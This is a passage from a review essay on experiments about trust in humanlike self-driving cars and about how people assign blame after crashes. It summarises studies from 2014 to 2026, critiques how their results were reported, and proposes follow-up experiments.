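Cohn and colleagues write that people in the 2014 study anthropomorphized and trusted the ordinary car least, the plain self-driving car "slightly more", and Iris most. This order is correct for perceived mind and the overall trust score. But on both measures, the increase from the ordinary car to the plain self-driving car was larger than the increase from the plain self-driving car to Iris. They also leave out that self-reported trust and calmness in the crash followed different patterns.

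Other summaries vary in accuracy. Mao and colleagues write only that trust was greater with the humanlike features. Carter and colleagues wrongly write that the features increased startle and heart rate, when people with Iris were calmer. They also say that self-reported trust rose. Zieger and colleagues correctly report that the difference in self-reported trust was not significant and that the effect was in the physical measures.

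### From more trust to better-placed trust

In 2014 the main worry was that people wouldn't use self-driving cars, so more trust looked like progress. Several later researchers aim instead for calibrated trust, which matches how well the car actually performs. By that standard the Iris result is less attractive, because people trusted the car more even though it drove no better.

Designing for trust can conflict with designing for safety. Zieger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on how a car should explain its automatic actions. People trusted the car most and felt least anxious when its messages gave only the reason for an action. They drove most safely when the messages also explained how the car would carry it out, but those messages made them the most anxious.

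Humanlike design can still help people calibrate their trust, because they already know how to read human signals, but only if the machine can accurately communicate its own reliability. Besides SAM's questioning tone, Carter and colleagues cite a study in which a cartoon character shrugged whenever a partly automated car was uncertain. With the character, people trusted the car more, adjusted their trust to its performance better, and responded faster. A voice is also practical for someone watching the road.

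Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, doubts that the talking assistants in cars can do that. NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI already sell cars with animated assistants, which mostly handle things like entertainment. In research on self-driving cars, the assistant is nearly always separate from the software that drives. If a passenger asks why the car braked, the assistant may have to guess, as another passenger would, but it answers as though it were the car itself. Passengers might come to depend on explanations that are only guesses, and feel betrayed when they find out.

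Iris's voice was also separate from the steering. This did no harm in a simulator where the script was always right, but on a real road, a confident voice could say a lane was clear when the driving system had failed to check it.

No one knows how often this would mislead people. Hardin presents an argument with no new data, and notes that researchers haven't studied how passengers react to learning that the assistant isn't the driver. Hardin also accepts that these assistants have benefits, such as warning of danger or making it easier to take back control.

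The obvious fixes have problems too. In one experiment that Hardin cites, researchers used one voice for the driving system and another for everything else, and trust didn't change. Connecting the assistant directly to the driving system would make its explanations more accurate, but passengers might then be able to influence the driving by talking to it. If someone complained that the car was too cautious, the car might start cutting off other traffic. Hardin proposes an experiment with assistants that are connected to the driving system to different degrees. Researchers would tell some passengers about the connection partway through the drive and measure how their trust and sense of risk changed.

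## Later tests of blame after an accident, 2014 to 2026

In his May 2014 essay for Slate, Waytz asked who is to blame when a person and an autonomous machine work together and something goes wrong. He wrote that if another vehicle hit a driver people trusted, they would probably blame that driver less than an incompetent one, even if neither could have foreseen the crash. He thought people treated Iris like the trusted driver, and added that insurance companies were surely paying attention.

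The comparison covers only crashes that somebody else caused, so it doesn't help much with mistakes that a person and a machine make together. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes in bank lending in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Across four studies, about 1,800 people considered a case in which a pair of workers made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no sign of which worker had caused it. They held a human worker (sometimes themselves) 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the partner was an AI system than when it was another person. The explanation that fit the data was that people thought the AI had less freedom to act. How much of a mind they saw in it did not explain the difference.

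### A car that hits a pedestrian

The closest follow-up to the 2014 blame result comes from Cardiff University. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues began with cars that had no humanlike features in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023). They showed six road incidents to 206 people in the UK, telling half the people that a computer was driving and the other half that an experienced person was. People blamed the computer more in five of the six incidents. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado also found, in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was.

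The exception in Cardiff was that people blamed the human driver more when the car overtook a stopped bus and a pedestrian stepped out from in front of the bus. A second experiment linked this to how easily a person could have foreseen the accident, since a stopped bus is a sign that passengers may be about to cross.

*“Warning!” Benefits and Pitfalls of Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicle Informational Assistants* (Wallbridge, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments that used the bus incident. Participants watched a video showing the view from the driver's seat of a self-driving car. The car followed a bus, stopped behind it and pulled out when the road looked clear. A pedestrian then broke the UK's Highway Code by walking out when it was too late for the car to stop. The video froze, and a caption explained that the pedestrian had minor injuries.

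In three of the six versions, a small humanoid robot called Nao appeared to sit on the dashboard, and the other three had no robot. Each set of three had one version with no speech, one with impersonal speech ("the vehicle is") and one with conversational speech ("we are", "I am"). Both kinds of speech used the same voice. Viewers then rated their trust on three measures and how much they blamed the car and the pedestrian, from 0 to 100.

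In Experiment 1, with 296 people, the robot changed neither trust nor blame. Average blame for the car ranged from about 50 to almost 70, and it was lower with impersonal speech than with silence (p = .002). Trust was higher with impersonal speech than with silence on one of the three trust measures, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .052). Wallbridge and colleagues write in their discussion that impersonal speech also lowered blame compared with conversational speech, but they don't report that difference in their results section.

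The lower blame may have come entirely from what the speech told viewers, rather than from the car sounding human. Viewers who heard the speech learned what the car was doing and planning, while the other viewers did not. In the 2014 study, by contrast, an experimenter read nearly the same information to people in the plain self-driving car.

Some viewers complained that the assistant kept announcing that it was looking for a chance to overtake. For Experiment 2, with 199 people, the researchers had it say that it was not looking to overtake until the bus had stopped. On the single-question measure, people now trusted the car more with the robot than without it. The robot made the clearest difference with conversational speech, adding about 18 points. The other two trust measures showed no significant overall effect.

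In the results of Experiment 2, people blamed the car more when the robot sat silently (almost 80 out of 100) than when it spoke in either style or when a silent car had no robot. The abstract, however, reports no effect on blame in this experiment. Wallbridge and colleagues suggest that a silent robot looks like a technical failure. That is plausible, but neither of the other experiments found the same pattern, so the difference could be due to chance.

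In Experiment 3, 192 people first watched the car safely overtake two stopped buses and wait behind two others. Trust rose with each bus and fell sharply after the crash. When the car used conversational speech, trust fell further if there was also a robot. But neither trust nor blame after the crash differed significantly between the versions.

These experiments count against the idea that humanlike design generally protects a car from blame, but they are not a close test of the 2014 result. Iris was hit by another vehicle, whereas the car in these experiments hit someone after choosing to overtake. People tended to blame it slightly more than the pedestrian who broke the rules, so they hardly saw it as innocent. In Experiment 3, the robot also did not make the assistant seem significantly more competent, and people were supposed to have excused Iris because the car seemed competent.

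The choice of incident may also have mattered. This was the only one of the six cases in which people expected more of a human driver, so they might have held a more humanlike car to a higher standard. One viewer found it disconcerting that the car "took its eyes off the road" when the robot turned its head, despite knowing that the car did not use the robot's eyes to see.

### Machines that cause harm

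When a machine itself does the damage, people tend to blame it more if they see more of a mind in it. In *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023), 145 people read short descriptions of accidents, including one in which a metal rod impaled a worker's shoulder in a car factory. The descriptions were identical except that some involved an "autonomous robot" and others a "machine". On seven-point scales, people rated the robots 0.27 points higher on agency and 0.29 points higher on blame. A second study, with 143 people, found similar differences. Participants saw almost no capacity for feeling in either the robots or the machines, so agency alone seems to be enough for blame.

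In a third study, 282 people read about a military robot that opened fire during a raid in which a civilian girl was fatally injured. They blamed the robot more when the description made it sound more sophisticated (3.53 against 2.95). This is better evidence of cause and effect, because Dawtry and Callan varied the robot's apparent agency directly. But the descriptions also differed in how closely humans supervised the robot, which could itself affect blame.

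Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, studied moral offenses by AI systems. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that either put high-status people first in line for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Some read only that it was an AI, while others read a description of it as a tall 30-year-old man called Tay who liked hiking and *Star Wars* and had a dog. The human description raised perceived mind from 2.31 to 3.03 on a seven-point scale and blame for the AI by about 0.7 points.

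Giving the AI a dog and a favorite film did not change how much people trusted or liked it. The 2014 argument about Iris was that a car with a mind seems more competent, but these details can make an AI seem more like a person without making it seem better at its job, so there was no reason for them to protect it from blame. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, describe an older experiment with a consistent result, in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for failing at a task.

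### Faces and names on self-driving cars

Two groups of researchers in Germany studied self-driving cars specifically. In *From Cute to Incompetent*, Messer, Pape and colleagues (2024) gave the car in their pictures large headlights and a small grille so that its front resembled a baby's face. Participants read a news report that the car had collided with a cyclist, who had minor injuries. Messer and colleagues conclude that the baby face makes people hold the car less responsible when a driver has to be ready to take over, but more responsible when the car is fully autonomous.

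The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. In Study 2, with 146 people, the baby-faced autonomous car scored 6.00 for responsibility, while the average for both autonomous cars was 6.37. The plain one must therefore have scored higher, probably around 6.7. So the baby face lowered responsibility scores a lot for the partly automated car and less for the autonomous one.

Their Study 3, with 258 people, is more relevant to Iris. Participants thought the baby-faced autonomous car was less able than the plain one, and they held a car more responsible when it seemed less able. This weakly supports the 2014 idea that a car is blamed less if it seems competent, since the 95% interval for the face's effect on responsibility through perceived ability ran from 0.001 to 0.49.

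Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, tested whether naming an autonomous car's driving system changed how people judged the car's actions in an accident. In their second experiment, run in Düsseldorf, 755 people judged accidents in which a vehicle could either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit and kill one, two or five pedestrians. They rated how morally justifiable the vehicle's action was on a six-point scale. The average rating was 3.39 for human drivers, 2.86 for an autonomous car with no name, and 3.11 for one whose driving system was called "Alina". The name closed nearly half the gap between the autonomous car and human drivers.

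Judging whether an action is justifiable is different from judging who is to blame for it, but Mayer and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which humanlike presentation also narrowed the difference in blame between humans and machines. One described a car's decisions in terms of thoughts and feelings, and the other gave a robot a more human appearance. If people judge humanlike machines more as they judge humans, they would judge them less harshly in the many cases where people are harder on machines, but more harshly in cases like the Cardiff bus incident.

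### The same crash with the fault reversed

These findings would be consistent if a humanlike machine gets less blame when someone else is at fault and more when it is at fault itself. A model of blame by the psychologist Bertram Malle and others suggests why. In this model, people judge an unintended harm partly by who had a duty to prevent it and who was able to.

In the 2014 study's crash, another vehicle pulls out and hits the car. Iris has seemed able to anticipate events, so people may assume it would have avoided the crash if any car could, and therefore blame the other driver.

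If Iris pulls out and hits the other vehicle, its apparent ability to anticipate events counts against it, because it should have seen the vehicle coming. If the plain car did the same, people might just call it defective and blame the company that built it.

Most of the evidence fits this account. Machines were blamed more for having a mind when they had caused the harm, and the car was blamed less when it had been hit. Even the Düsseldorf result can fit, because the car kills someone whatever it does and so isn't clearly at fault. But the experiments also differed in their machines, humanlike features and questions, and any of these could explain the conflicting results instead.

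The difference in questions is a particular worry because Dawtry and Callan, like Joo, measured blame for the machine separately from blame for people, while the 2014 score combined the two. Humanlike features might have shifted blame from the company to the car, lowering the combined score even if people blamed Iris itself more. In that case, who caused the crash might not matter at all. Waytz wrote in Slate that people blamed and punished the car, the engineer and the company less, but the published article gives only the combined score.

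An experiment could settle this by showing each person one of four crashes, varying whether the car is Iris or the plain car and whether the car or the other driver is at fault. If competence always reduces blame, people should blame Iris less than the plain car in both kinds of crash. If agency always increases blame, they should blame Iris more in both. If the reconciliation is right, they should blame Iris less when the other driver is at fault and more when the car is at fault.

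Both cars should give passengers the same information, and the crash that the car causes has to be avoidable. Participants should give separate ratings of blame for the car, the company and the other driver, and separate ratings of the car's competence and agency. Video would avoid the 2014 team's difficulty in making participants' own cars cause the same accident. The researchers would need about 250 people per version, or 1,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.25, about half the corrected 2014 effect on blame.

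No experiment of this kind seems to have appeared by late 2026. The nearest is *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), which varied whether a human or a machine broke a norm. People blamed whichever one broke it, and the size of this effect did not depend on whether it was a human or a machine. In a third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. These results suggest that fault matters more than the kind of agent, but they don't show how blame for a humanlike machine would compare with blame for a plain one.

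### What manufacturers stand to gain or lose

In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, Pöllänen, Read and colleagues (2020) asked 396 people about crashes between vehicles and pedestrians. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, people put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government.

The other driver caused the crash in the 2014 study and would normally be liable for it, so the result is less favorable to carmakers than it looks. A manufacturer has more to lose when its own car is at fault, and the later studies offer little sign of protection in that case. Messer and colleagues found no effect of the car's face on how much responsibility people assigned to the manufacturer. Dawtry and Callan found that people blamed the humans in charge equally whether the accident involved a robot or a machine, and always blamed them more than the robot.

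Joo found that people blamed the company less when they saw more of a mind in the AI, but only in the two studies where participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility, so a bigger share for the AI left less for someone else. When people rated each party separately, the company's blame did not fall. Only one of the two studies was an experiment. It had 101 participants, and its result was barely significant (p = .045) on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The result would not have been significant on the usual two-tailed test.

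American juries assign percentages of fault, which is similar to the artificial questionnaire task of dividing up 100% of the blame. They can't assign any to an AI system, because it isn't a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 mock jurors cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, and 36% of the jurors put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the method of calculation, the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or to the person who had used the AI.

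If jurors treat car crashes the same way, people injured by a humanlike car could lose compensation because the car seems to have a mind. Under the strictest American rule, contributory negligence, victims get no compensation if they are even slightly at fault. The cases in the experiment didn't involve cars, and a passenger in a fully autonomous car has less control than someone who writes instructions for a chatbot, so blame might shift differently. For generative AI, Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover all the compensation they are owed from any one company or user that deployed or used the system carelessly.
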